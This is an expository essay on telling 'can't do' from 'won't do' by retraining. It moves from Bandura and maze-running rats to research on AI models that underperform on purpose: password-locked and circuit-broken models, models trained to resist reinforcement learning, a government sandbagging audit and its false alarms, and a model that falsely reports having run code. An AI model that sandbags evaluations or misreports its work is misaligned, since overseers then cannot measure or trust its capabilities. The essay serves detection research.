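Neal Miller and John Dollard had earlier proposed that children learn by imitation only if they perform the act and are rewarded for it. The children who saw the adult punished had mostly neither performed the acts nor been rewarded for them, yet they knew the acts as well as the other children did. *Albert Bandura*, a page from the University of Texas at El Paso, concludes that in general reward gives people an incentive to show a behavior but does not affect whether they acquire it. The claim about acquisition goes further than the experiment. Bandura found that what happened to the adult had no effect on what the children learned, but some other reward, such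 as the fun of watching the film, could have played a part.

The case for a motivational deficit is unusually good here. The groups had seen the same aggressive acts and differed only in what followed them, so the expected consequences very likely held one group back. In most uses of the retraining test, by contrast, nobody knows why the behavior is missing.

It's less clear that the snacks and stickers themselves led the children to imitate the adult. The offer came with a request to show what the adult had done, and a child who has just seen an adult punished for hitting a doll may take such a request as permission. A group that got the request without the treats would have separated the two effects. This doesn't matter for the question of skill, since neither the request nor the treats specified which acts to perform, and the children could only have learned those from the film.

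### Can't do or won't do

School psychologists use the same idea to assess individual pupils. *Can't Do/Won't Do Assessment*, an undated course handout, describes the procedure. After a pupil does badly on a short test, the tester offers a reward for beating that score on another test of similar difficulty. The tester then calculates the gain as a percentage of the first score. A gain of 15% or more indicates a problem of motivation, and a smaller one indicates a lack of skill. If the gain is 15% or more but the new score is still below a set cut-off, the pupil has both problems. A pupil who lacks the skill should then get teaching and practice, and one who lacks motivation should get incentives.

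Suppose a pupil solves 20 subtraction problems without a reward, and the cut-off is 23. If the pupil solves 22 when offered a reward, the 10% gain suggests a lack of skill. If the pupil solves 24, the 20% gain suggests a lack of motivation. With a cut-off of 30, a score of 24 would suggest both.

The rule is easy to apply, but a fixed percentage is a crude way to separate a real gain from ordinary variation. Suppose a pupil averages 20, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 3, and first scores exactly 20. Even if the reward has no effect, the pupil has about a one-in-six chance of reaching 23, a 15% gain, next time. For a pupil who averages 60 and first scores 60, with the same variation, the chance of a 15% gain is roughly one in 700. Testers who use the rule are therefore much more likely to blame motivation by mistake when scores are low, and low scores are the usual reason for giving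 the test.

Choosing pupils for their low scores causes another problem. Some of them normally do better and were having a bad day. A pupil who usually solves 23 problems but managed only 20 will gain 15% on an ordinary day without any reward. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the pupil had not been trying.

The rule can also lead to the opposite mistake. A pupil who has the skill but doesn't care about the reward won't try any harder for it, and a tester following the rule will conclude that the pupil lacks the skill. The same problem arose with the rats when they didn't currently want the food in the maze. A tester could reduce both kinds of error by giving several short tests in mixed order, some with a reward and some without, and comparing the averages. Each pupil would then be compared with themselves, and one bad day would matter much less.

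### An incentive that does not teach

Despite its faults, the school test has one great advantage over retraining, which is that promising a pupil a sticker doesn't teach the pupil to subtract. If the offer is what raises the pupil's score, the pupil must have had the extra skill before the offer was made.

The maze gives a rough idea of how little information a reward can carry. It had 14 junctions with two ways to turn at each, which makes 2^14, or 16,384, possible sequences of turns, and picking out the right one takes 14 yes-or-no answers. Food in the last box gives only one, so the rats in Tolman and Honzik's third group couldn't have worked out the route from that. They also ran the maze once more on day 11, but the rats that found food every day did not normally learn the route from one run and one meal.

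Reinforcement learning can provide far more such answers, up to a thousand from a thousand attempts, which may be enough to teach a simple skill from scratch.

The timing also differs. A pupil hears about the reward before starting and can try harder on the first problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes only after an attempt and works by changing the network's parameters, so an experimenter cannot give the network an incentive without also giving it practice. Describing the reward in the prompt avoids the practice, but it works only on a model that responds to such offers.

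That makes a comparison group more important for networks than it was for rats, but a retraining test that only measures one agent before and after doesn't have one. The usual remedy is a control learner, but a suitable one is hard to find. Haney and Seward decided which rats went into the maze, so they could choose rats that had never been in it. An experimenter with a large language model seldom knows everything in its training data, and so can't be sure which skills it has had a chance to learn.

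## Language models with skills hidden on purpose

Experimenters can try the retraining test on a skill they know is there. They take a language model that clearly has the skill, train it to hide the skill, and check whether brief retraining brings it back. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with their password-locked models, and several later groups have used the same design.

### How the lock works

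A password-locked model imitates a strong model when the prompt contains a set password and a weak model when it doesn't. To build one, experimenters collect a strong and a weak answer to each training problem, then fine-tune the model to give the strong answer when the password surrounds the problem and the weak answer otherwise. Greenblatt and colleagues used the password "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" To keep other odd phrases from triggering strong answers, they put a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", in 80% of the prompts paired with a weak answer.

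The experimenter can measure the hidden skill by adding the password, and then work out how much of it the retraining has brought out:

recovered share = (score after retraining − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

Suppose a model solves 60% of problems with the password and 20% without it. If it solves 50% without the password after retraining, the retraining has recovered 75% of the hidden performance. With an ordinary model, nobody would know whether 50% was the best it could do.

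Greenblatt and colleagues ran the experiment on four realistic tasks. The numbers in the models' names give their size in billions of parameters.

| Task | Problems | Model that received the lock | Weak model it imitated | Demonstrations used in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
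| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations from GPT-4 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | The correct answers |

A fifth task tested whether the method of locking a model affects the results. In this invented task, small models apply chains of functions to four numbers.

For each of the four realistic tasks, they used 10% of the problems to train the weak model, 40% to lock the strong one and 30% to retrain it, and held out the remaining 20% for the final test.

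### One demonstration, many times over

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers are more informative than multiple-choice ones and harder to memorize. The correct choice among four equally likely options carries only two bits of information, so 300 such answers carry at most 600 bits. The model can learn much more about what kind of answer to give from a page of working.

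Retraining on a single demonstration took more gradient steps than the phrase suggests. For small sets of k demonstrations, Greenblatt and colleagues considered 256/k, 512/k and 1,024/k passes through the set, so a model given one demonstration trained on it at least 256 times. They reported results for whichever number of passes gave the best average test score over three runs, which makes the results look slightly better than an experimenter could expect without knowing the test scores in advance.

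One demonstration seems unlikely to have taught Deepseek-7B-Coder the skill, because several hundred did not teach it to a smaller model. To make the weak models, Greenblatt and colleagues had fine-tuned Pythia-1B to imitate the strong model on a tenth of the problems, about 380 for code, so that it would at least attempt the task. It still wrote poor code. This is only rough evidence, since Pythia-1B is much smaller than Deepseek-7B-Coder and so isn't a proper control learner.

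### Unlocking one skill unlocks others

Better evidence comes from retraining a model on one kind of problem and testing it on another. Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model on both code and mathematics, then retrained it on 512 demonstrations from only one of them. They did the same with branches of mathematics, levels of difficulty and groups of MMLU subjects. In most cases the retraining restored about as much performance as retraining on 512 demonstrations drawn from the full range of problems. The results were least consistent between groups of MMLU subjects.

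Training a model on solutions to programming exercises teaches it very little geometry. If that training restores the model's skill at geometry, the model must already have had most of that skill. Testing on a different subject in this way is much harder to pass by fast learning than testing on new problems of the same type as the training examples, and an experimenter can do it with a model whose history is unknown.

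Greenblatt and colleagues also trained models with a different password for each subject, and retraining on one subject still unlocked the others. The shared password therefore does not fully explain the spread from one skill to another. These locks worked less well, though, with a smaller gap between performance with and without the password. The researchers suggest that the correct answer in general is more salient to a model than the correct answer in a particular subject, such as biology.

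The locking also affected subjects that were left out of it. Without the password, the model still performed badly on them, and it needed about as many demonstrations to recover as on the locked subjects. A model may therefore fail at several related tasks because a single habit of answering well has been suppressed.

The trigger can also be the language and notation of a problem rather than a phrase. In one variation, the model learned to solve mathematics problems well in English with ordinary notation and badly in Spanish with plain-text notation. Although it had never seen a good Spanish solution during the locking, a few demonstrations in Spanish were enough to improve its performance. The lock apparently suppressed something more general than memorized answers.

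### When the demonstrations are poor

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the demonstrations, including their faults. Greenblatt and colleagues tried demonstrations from Llama-7B, a model better than the weak one but much worse than the locked model with its password. After training on them, the locked model did better than Llama-7B but often far worse than it did with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. An experimenter who saw the score level off might mistake that score for the limit of the model's ability, though it was closer to the limit of Llama-7B's.

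This is a practical problem for safety tests. In 2024 Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a model may have skills that no person or older model can demonstrate.

Even good demonstrations can fail to recover a hidden skill fully. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, fine-tuning on the reference explanations never brought the model up to its score with the password. The strong model had been trained further on its own scored attempts, and its explanations had become better than the references. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong model's explanations as demonstrations, the locked model recovered almost fully. But an auditor wouldn't have those explanations, since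 the model that could produce them is the one under test.

### When no attempt succeeds

If nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can recognize a correct answer, the experimenter can use reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In expert iteration, one of their methods, the model attempted 640 problems, they fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated the cycle. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining mistakes. It took up to 50 rounds, or 32,000 attempts, which is much more than training on a few demonstrations requires.

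Reinforcement learning did worse on mathematics. Without the password, the model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at MATH, so it produced few correct solutions to reward. The method failed on models locked to output random text. In a post about the experiments, Roger and Greenblatt conclude that reinforcement learning usually works against password locks and fails only if the starting model is really bad.

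The arithmetic of the update explains why. Many methods for language models sample a group of attempts at the same problem and compare them. Each attempt gets a weight

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r_i is its reward, r̄ the average reward in the group and σ the standard deviation. (A small constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, it gets a weight of about 3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and every weight is zero, so the problem has no effect on the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a proof of this, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it holds for four methods, including the one that paper introduces.

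A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has about a 1.6% chance of any success in 16 attempts. At rates this low, the chance is roughly the rate times the number of attempts, so an experimenter can compensate by using more problems. With 1,000 problems and 16 attempts at each, about 16 attempts should succeed. But if the model succeeds once in a million tries, the chance of any success in those 16,000 attempts is still only 1.6%. The relevant rate is the one without the password, so a model could solve nearly every problem with the password and still produce no successes for reinforcement learning to reward.

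Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, looked for ways past this barrier. They asked a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to find a path from the center of a star-shaped network to the tip of one of its arms. With ten arms of ten points each, the model never found the path, and training it with any of four reinforcement learning methods didn't change that. Three of these were newer methods that either credit individual steps within an answer or reward the model for getting at least one of several attempts right. All four methods worked on a small network with three arms, where the model succeeded about 20% of the time before training.

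Mixing in easier networks with five arms of five points did help. The model learned those and eventually solved the hard ones as well. Other easy networks were no use. For example, after training with two-armed networks, the model often tried only two arms of a large network before giving its answer.

However, adding easy problems to avoid missing a latent skill may teach the model that skill and so produce a false positive. Prakash and Buvanesh also trained a model only on the networks with five arms, and it solved about 65% of the large ones, evidently because the easier problems had taught it a way of searching that carried over.

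Another remedy is to fine-tune the model on a few mediocre demonstrations first, so that it sometimes succeeds, and then switch to reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this often reached a high score in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. They advise stopping the first stage earlier than test scores alone would justify, presumably because a model that imitates mediocre answers too closely stops producing better ones. Ryd and colleagues reported in April 2026 that, under weak supervision, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning worked when combined, but neither was reliable alone.

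A low success rate can be deliberate. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) found that models can be trained to resist later reinforcement learning, although supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations still restored the skill.

### Harder locks and conflicting results

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared ways of bringing out hidden skills. To make the skills harder to bring out, they added circuit-breaking to a password lock. Circuit-breaking is a form of training that disrupts the network's internal activity, in this case when the password is missing. They found that prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden skills, but only fine-tuning worked for code, and they recommended fine-tuning.

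Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, confirmed the value of fine-tuning for plain password locks. They locked eleven models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on grade-school science questions. On average, fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the hidden performance, depending on the model. (Anything above 100% means that the retrained model did slightly better than the locked one with its password.)

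When they added circuit-breaking, fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, although the model certainly still had the skill. With the password, it scored within four percentage points of the original. They had stored the circuit-breaking in a separate set of parameters, and when they removed it, the ordinary password lock came back. Anyone who relied on fine-tuning alone would have missed a skill that the model had almost in full.

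Results on the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released are less clear-cut. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on four of these models, all based on the Mistral family. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, averaged over five trials for the three kinds of training.

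| Method | Password lock, base model | Password lock, instruction-tuned model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Training a few selected parts of the network | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

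Full fine-tuning did badly on the models with plain password locks, although Le and colleagues found it almost perfect in that case. These models still had the skill, because they answered more than half the questions correctly when given five examples in the prompt. The circuit-broken base model, supposedly the harder case, recovered far better than the base model with only a password lock.

The number of demonstrations may explain part of the conflict. Niyigaba and colleagues compared results with four and sixteen demonstrations on another model, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. If Niyigaba and colleagues used similarly few on the password-locked models, that could explain most of these misses. The two groups also used different locks, and Le and colleagues built theirs themselves. Neither difference explains the result for the circuit-broken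 base model.

The last row of the table shows that the result depends on what is trained as well as on the number of examples. Niyigaba and colleagues compared the network's activity when the model answered honestly with its activity when it sandbagged. They identified the attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, whose links to related heads had weakened most. They then switched those heads off and trained a small correction for each. With the same demonstrations as full fine-tuning and far fewer trained parameters, this raised the score on the password-locked models from 28% and 18% to 52%. Evidently, retraining can miss a skill because of a poor choice of what to train, even when the demonstrations contain enough information.

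Relying on a single retraining run is also risky. Niyigaba and colleagues tested models that they had only instructed to underperform. After full fine-tuning, one of them, Qwen3-32B, averaged 77% on a set of science questions over five trials, with a spread of plus or minus 32 points. A single run could therefore have shown almost complete recovery or very little.

### How closely a lock resembles an unused skill

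A password-locked model is a good test case for brief retraining because its builders know which skill it hides. But they trained it to hide that skill in a short final stage, and brief retraining may undo this more easily than it would undo a habit formed over all of a model's training.

Greenblatt and colleagues compared two ways of training locked models on an invented task with 32 simple functions. The weak behavior was to leave the numbers unchanged for 16 of the functions. Some models learned all the functions first and received the lock afterwards, while others learned the strong and weak behavior together from the first training step. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but still only a small number of demonstrations. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models had only 18 million parameters, and the size of the difference may not be the same in a large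 model.

Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's poor answers, which should have taught them nothing, but scores rose slightly on two of the four realistic tasks. This suggests that almost any further training may slightly loosen a lock that was added later. On the invented task, the rise appeared only in models that had received the lock later, though the researchers call that finding preliminary. The effect is too small to explain how much skill the models recovered when trained on good demonstrations.

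Le and colleagues found something close to a switch inside their locked models. They recorded the network's activity with and without the password and computed the direction in which the two differed. Then, without changing any parameters, they set the activity along that direction to its with-password value at five layers of the network. This recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance. In one model they moved the value gradually from the locked state to the unlocked one. Accuracy stayed low for about half the distance and then rose steeply, passing its midpoint around 61% of the way. A skill that a model neglects for some other reason may have no such switch, and could then be much harder to bring back with a few demonstrations.

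Le and colleagues found a similar structure in models that had learned through reinforcement learning to give wrong answers whenever the prompt looked like a test. But the direction differed for each way of producing sandbagging. A direction that worked for a model instructed to underperform recovered practically nothing in a password-locked model. They did not test naturally occurring sandbagging, and these differences are a reason not to assume it would behave like a password lock.

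The locked skill has also been practiced unusually recently. While learning to hide its ability, the coding model trained eight times on good answers to about 1,500 problems, with the password in the prompt. Roger and Greenblatt note that a model that sandbags for its own reasons would instead have to work out good answers by reasoning and generalizing, so a password-locked model may need fewer demonstrations to recover. A sandbagging model might also influence how it generalizes from its retraining, which no password-locked model does. But they add that smarter models generally learn from fewer examples, so future models could be easier to unlock than these.

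The design probably also makes it too easy for reinforcement learning to recover the hidden skill. The weak models had learned their task by imitating the strong one, so even their bad answers were the right kind of attempt, and some succeeded. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a real model with a hidden skill might never use it by chance.

Every password-locked model has the hidden skill, so these experiments measure only how often retraining fails to reveal it. Measuring false alarms also requires models without a hidden skill, such as those in a later UK audit. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, included comparisons of this kind and studied some behavior that nobody had installed. They looked at tendencies rather than skills, meaning things all the models could do but only some were inclined to do.

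One of the models Kane and colleagues studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes writes that it has run code when it hasn't. An earlier search had found this behavior only after a very large number of prompts. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model for 100 steps on examples of the behavior, updating only 5% of the parameters in a small add-on. The model then showed the behavior at 64% of the level it reached when they trained the whole add-on. They did the same with two behaviors the search had not found, lashing out at the user in anger and recommending hard drugs, and the model learned neither. When they trained the whole add-on, the model learned all three, so the test no longer separated the behavior the search had found from the other two.

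This is encouraging because brief retraining picked out something that nobody had planted for the experimenters to find. But the model may have been slow to learn angry outbursts and advice to take hard drugs because it first had to unlearn safety training that discourages both. The results for another model, Gemma3-27b-it, are less open to this objection. It tends to express distress in long conversations, and it learned to do so readily with fewer trained parameters than it needed to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often their method gives false alarms or misses.

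## A blinded audit and its false alarms

The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a 2025 audit. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran it with colleagues from the research organization FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. One team built two models that underperformed on purpose and three benign models that did not. A second team, the auditors, had to work out which models were underperforming on purpose without knowing how the first team had made them.

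### One transcript per task

The audit used five tasks: reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), programs to complete (BigCodeBench), multiple-choice science questions written by experts (GPQA Diamond), a hacking exercise in which the model types commands to find hidden text (Intercode CTF), and tic-tac-toe. For comparison, the auditors had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they knew to be benign.

The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on the hacking exercise. The benign models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, had harmless quirks. For example, Baobab overused double negatives, and Yew was a copy of the reference model with 300 extra layers that passed their input along unchanged.

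The auditors first worked without retraining any model and classified one of the five correctly. They then got permission to retrain. For each model and task, they looked for a question that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, reliably answered correctly and the tested model reliably got wrong. They fine-tuned the tested model on a single transcript of Claude's correct answer. They tested the model before training and after 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 passes over the transcript, and kept the version with the largest gain. They used only one transcript because they hoped benign models would learn little from it.

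This procedure brought out the hidden skills. Cedar exceeded its password score on all five tasks, and Oak did so on the hacking exercise. Yet the auditors classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than they would have averaged by flipping a coin. The table shows the probability they assigned to each model sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Before they could retrain | After |
|---|---|---|---|
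| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a benign one. The auditors probably exaggerated their numbers to meet these limits, so 49% means little more than that they judged the model benign.

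Lack of time explains part of the poor result. Taylor and Bloom explain in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that the auditors never retrained models on the hacking exercise, the only task on which Oak was sandbagging. They didn't retrain Yew at all, so their wrong verdict on it came from earlier methods. When the researchers ran the missing tests afterwards, Oak improved greatly and Yew only modestly. With those results, the auditors would probably have classified four of the five models correctly. The remaining mistake is the false alarm on Baobab, which the retraining results partly supported.

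### Gains in models with nothing to hide

The next table gives the gains in percentage points, calculated from rounded scores. It includes the tests run after the game. A dash means there is no retraining result.

| Model and source of the gain | BIG-Bench Hard | BigCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | Intercode CTF | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, password | 15 | 4 | 8 | 27 | 37 |
| Cedar, retraining | 17 | 9 | 17 | 28 | 41 |
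| Oak, password | 0 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Oak, retraining | 7 | 6 | 5 | 36 | – |
| Baobab, retraining | 0 | 2 | 10 | – | 70 |
| Maple, retraining | 0 | 0 | 5 | – | 54 |
| Yew, retraining | 6 | 0 | 9 | 7 | – |
| Reference model, retraining | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and the auditors kept their estimate of a 90% probability that it was sandbagging there. The reference model gained 10 points on the reasoning puzzles. The auditors knew this model was benign, so they trusted the method less after seeing the result.

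Ten points is a natural cut-off because the auditors had to flag any task on which a model did at least 10 points worse without its password. Leaving tic-tac-toe aside, a 10-point rule would catch both sandbagging models, but it would also flag two of the four benign models, Baobab and the reference model. These false alarms arise partly because a model tested on several tasks has several chances to set one off. A 15-point rule would classify all six models correctly, but only someone who had already seen the results would know to choose it, and six models are far too few to show that it would work again.

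The auditors also checked whether retraining on one task improved performance on the others. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that unlocking one skill unlocks others, and the auditors hoped that benign models would show less of this effect. But retraining on a single BigCodeBench transcript raised the reference model's score on the reasoning puzzles by about 10 points, as much as retraining on a puzzle transcript did. In Cedar, retraining on a GPQA Diamond transcript added 17 points on the hacking exercise and 41 on tic-tac-toe.

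This check misled the auditors about Oak. They retrained it on a reasoning puzzle and a programming problem, saw no improvement on the hacking exercise, and lowered their estimate that it was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. Oak's lock depended on how the prompt presented the tools Oak could use, and retraining on tasks without tools left the lock in place. Taylor and Bloom report that retraining a model on a task where it wasn't sandbagging generally did not remove sandbagging on other tasks. Transfer between tasks was therefore an unreliable sign of sandbagging, since it appeared in a benign model but not in Oak.

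The transferred gain is still good evidence that the reference model already had most of what it needed to solve more of the puzzles, but the model had not been withholding anything.

### One game of tic-tac-toe

A model passed the tic-tac-toe task if it won or drew against a program that plays perfectly. The program always gave the same replies to the same moves, so a model could pass by repeating its moves from a transcript of one successful game, without understanding how to play.

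The recipe is also very short. If the opponent's replies are fixed, a player who moves first has at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 945 possible sequences of moves. Picking out one takes fewer than ten yes-or-no answers, compared with 14 for the route through the rats' maze.

Baobab went from 28% to 98% after retraining on one game, and Maple went from 5% to 59%. These are the largest gains in the audit, and both models were benign. Baobab had no lock and still gained far more than Cedar, which rose from 59% to 100%. Cedar's gain is therefore almost no evidence of what it could do before retraining, although it fits with a hidden skill, especially as Cedar's password raised it to 96%. Cedar made the same gain after training on a science question, which is much better evidence because that transcript contained no moves to copy.

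The reference model already passed 97% of the time, so it had almost no room to improve and couldn't be used as a control for how much a weaker benign model might gain from one example.

The auditors had run into this problem before they could retrain anything. They put a successful game in Maple's prompt, saw its score rise from 5% to 48%, and took the rise as strong evidence of sandbagging. Some of the rise came from Maple making fewer mistakes entering its moves, and much of the rest could have come from copying moves from the example game.

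### Oak gained more than its password unlocked

Oak scored 28% on the hacking exercise without its password and 41% with it, so the lock hid 13 points. After retraining, it scored 64%, a gain of 36 points. That is a recovery of 277% of the hidden performance, by the formula used with other password-locked models.

The original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which auditors could not use for comparison, helps to explain the difference. It scored about 56% on this task before retraining. Oak scored 15 points lower even with its password, either because the builders' training may have damaged the model or because the password may have only partly restored its ability. Retraining on one transcript raised the original model's score to 63%, almost the same as the retrained Oak's. Of the 36 points Oak gained from retraining, about 13 came from recovering the ability that the password restores, about 15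 from reversing other effects of the builders' training, and about 8 from an improvement that an ordinary model also gets.

Oak often failed the exercise because it wrote its commands in a slightly wrong format, which the computer could not run. A correct transcript shows the right format, so a benign model with the same formatting problem would also gain from it. The builders noted that software tolerant of small formatting errors might have removed the gap between Oak's two scores without any retraining.

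An auditor without the password would see only the rise from 28% to 64% and might conclude that Oak had been hiding 36 points. The auditor would be right that Oak was sandbagging, but the estimate would be nearly three times too high. The overestimate would be smaller for Cedar on GPQA Diamond, where the password added 8 points and retraining added 17.

### The best of several passes

Keeping the pass with the largest gain also exaggerates the gain, because some of the difference between passes is luck. A score measured on n questions, by a model that answers each correctly with probability p, has a standard error of

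√[p(1 − p)/n]

Suppose a model gets 50% right on a test of 100 questions, so the standard error is 5 points. An experimenter tests it after each of ten retraining passes, but the retraining has changed nothing. If the ten measurements are independent, the best of them will be on average 1.54 standard errors, or almost 8 points, above the true score. Reporting only that pass would make chance variation look like a sizeable gain.

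In practice the measurements aren't independent, because each pass starts from the previous pass's final parameters and every version of the model answers the same questions. If the errors of any two passes have correlation r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 8 points to between 5 and 6.

The audit had six versions to choose from, counting the untrained model. The best of six independent measurements averages 1.27 standard errors too high, or about 6 points with 100 questions and 4.5 with 200. Those numbers of questions are realistic, since the hacking exercise had 78 challenges and the auditors used at most 100 questions per task when trying out prompts, then up to 200 in later tests, which they repeated three times. If the untrained model is one of the choices, the measured gain can't be negative, and none of the gains in the table is.

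Yew computes the same answers as the reference model, so the difference between their scores before retraining gives a rough estimate of the noise. Yew was very slow, and timeouts in some of its runs could have added to the difference. On the four tasks other than tic-tac-toe, the two models' scores differ by 1 to 4 points, which suggests a standard error of only about 2 points. Choosing the best of six would then add about 2.5 points. The benign models' gains on those four tasks average just under 5 points, so selection may account for half of a typical benign gain, but probably not for a gain of 10.

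At least one of the audit's false alarms seems to reflect a real improvement. In the test of transfer, the researchers retrained the reference model on a programming transcript, chose the version that did best at programming, and only then tested it on the reasoning puzzles. Selection therefore did not inflate its improvement of about 10 points on the puzzles.

### Latent or withheld

A model can have a latent skill without deliberately withholding it, so the same gain can be a correct sign of latent skill and a false alarm for sandbagging. The reference model's gain on the reasoning puzzles is one example, and Baobab's gain on GPQA Diamond may be another. To give Baobab its double negatives, the builders had trained it on correct answers from stronger models, including answers to GPQA Diamond questions. That training raised its score on the task from 42% to 55%. Taylor and Bloom suggest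 that such training can teach a model a task while also giving it a habit that hurts its performance, so that removing the habit improves the model further. If they are right, one transcript brought out about 10 points of skill that Baobab already had, and "latent skill" would be the correct verdict. On tic-tac-toe, even that verdict would be doubtful, because Baobab could have passed by copying.

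More precise measurement would not have solved the problem. Taylor and Bloom point out that a password lock is "not structurally different" from the ordinary case in which nobody has found the best way to prompt a benign model. Both models would do better under other circumstances, and retraining on a correct example can improve both. Cedar counts as a sandbagger in the audit because its builders designed it to underperform. Cedar itself may have learned only a reflex to answer like a weaker model, without having any goal in doing so.

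Taylor and Bloom consider two changes that could have made the groups easier to tell apart. The builders could have retrained the benign models on every task beforehand, leaving no improvement for the auditors to find. That would have made the game fairer, but nobody can do this for the models in a real audit, which may perform far below their best on many tasks. Alternatively, the rules could have required the sandbagging models to represent themselves as underperforming on purpose, which would have given auditors something to look for besides a gain in score. Taylor and Bloom think that models of this kind could give substantially different results.

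### Removing underperformance without detecting it

A developer who only wants a model to perform at its best doesn't need to know why it was underperforming. For that purpose, retraining works if no model ends up performing below its ability, and a gain in a benign model is welcome. An auditor looking for sandbagging has to avoid both misses and false alarms, which is much harder. The AI Security Institute therefore considers retraining on the tested task reliable for removing sandbagging but less reliable for detecting it.

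For this reason, Taylor and Bloom recommend that developers look into retraining models before testing them for dangerous skills. Retraining may make the score too high, as it would on tic-tac-toe, but overestimating a dangerous skill is usually safer than underestimating it. The evidence that retraining removes sandbagging, however, is still limited. Both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and both sandbagged because of a password lock, not for reasons of their own. A retrained model might also perform well only when it recognizes signs of training.

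Retraining also requires a correct example of the task, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Outside testers often lack the access needed to retrain a model.

Retraining that removes sandbagging may also raise the scores of benign models. The developer then gets a better estimate of what each model can do, but doesn't learn whether any of them was holding back. The AI Security Institute considers that worth knowing because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways too.

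## Networks whose earlier training is known

The auditors of Cedar and Oak had only one model they knew to be benign. Researchers who control a network's earlier training can choose better comparisons. They can teach a network something and then try to remove it, or leave the material out of its training altogether, and compare how retraining turns out.

### Facts that unlearning only hid

Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge, usually dangerous knowledge, from a model. Afterwards the model answers questions on the subject badly, but the knowledge may still be in its parameters. Some researchers had checked this by counting the training steps a model needed to answer well again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, objected that such a count has no reliable baseline. If the model recovers in 200 steps, the knowledge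 may still have been there, or 200 steps may be enough to learn it from scratch.

They avoided the problem by retraining on some of the removed facts and testing on others. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another and ran the unlearning on all of them. Then they retrained the model on 628 and tested it on another 157. One fact was that Pac-Man came out in 1980, and another was that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975. Relearning the first doesn't help a model guess the second. If the model can pick 1975 over 1971, 1973 and 1978 after retraining, and does equally well on other such questions, the answers must have come from its parameters. Retraining can bring them out because the unlearning suppressed all the facts together, so reversing the suppression for some may reverse it for the rest.

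Deeb and Roger have a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the parameters before unlearning and U(θ) the parameters after it. The unlearning has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the final parameters would not be predictably different. Reliable success on facts left out of the retraining shows that this condition fails.

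They tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3, in its version with 8 billion parameters. One method pushes the loss on the unwanted facts up instead of down, another (RMU) disturbs the network's internal activity when the topic comes up, and the last trains the model on wrong answers. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

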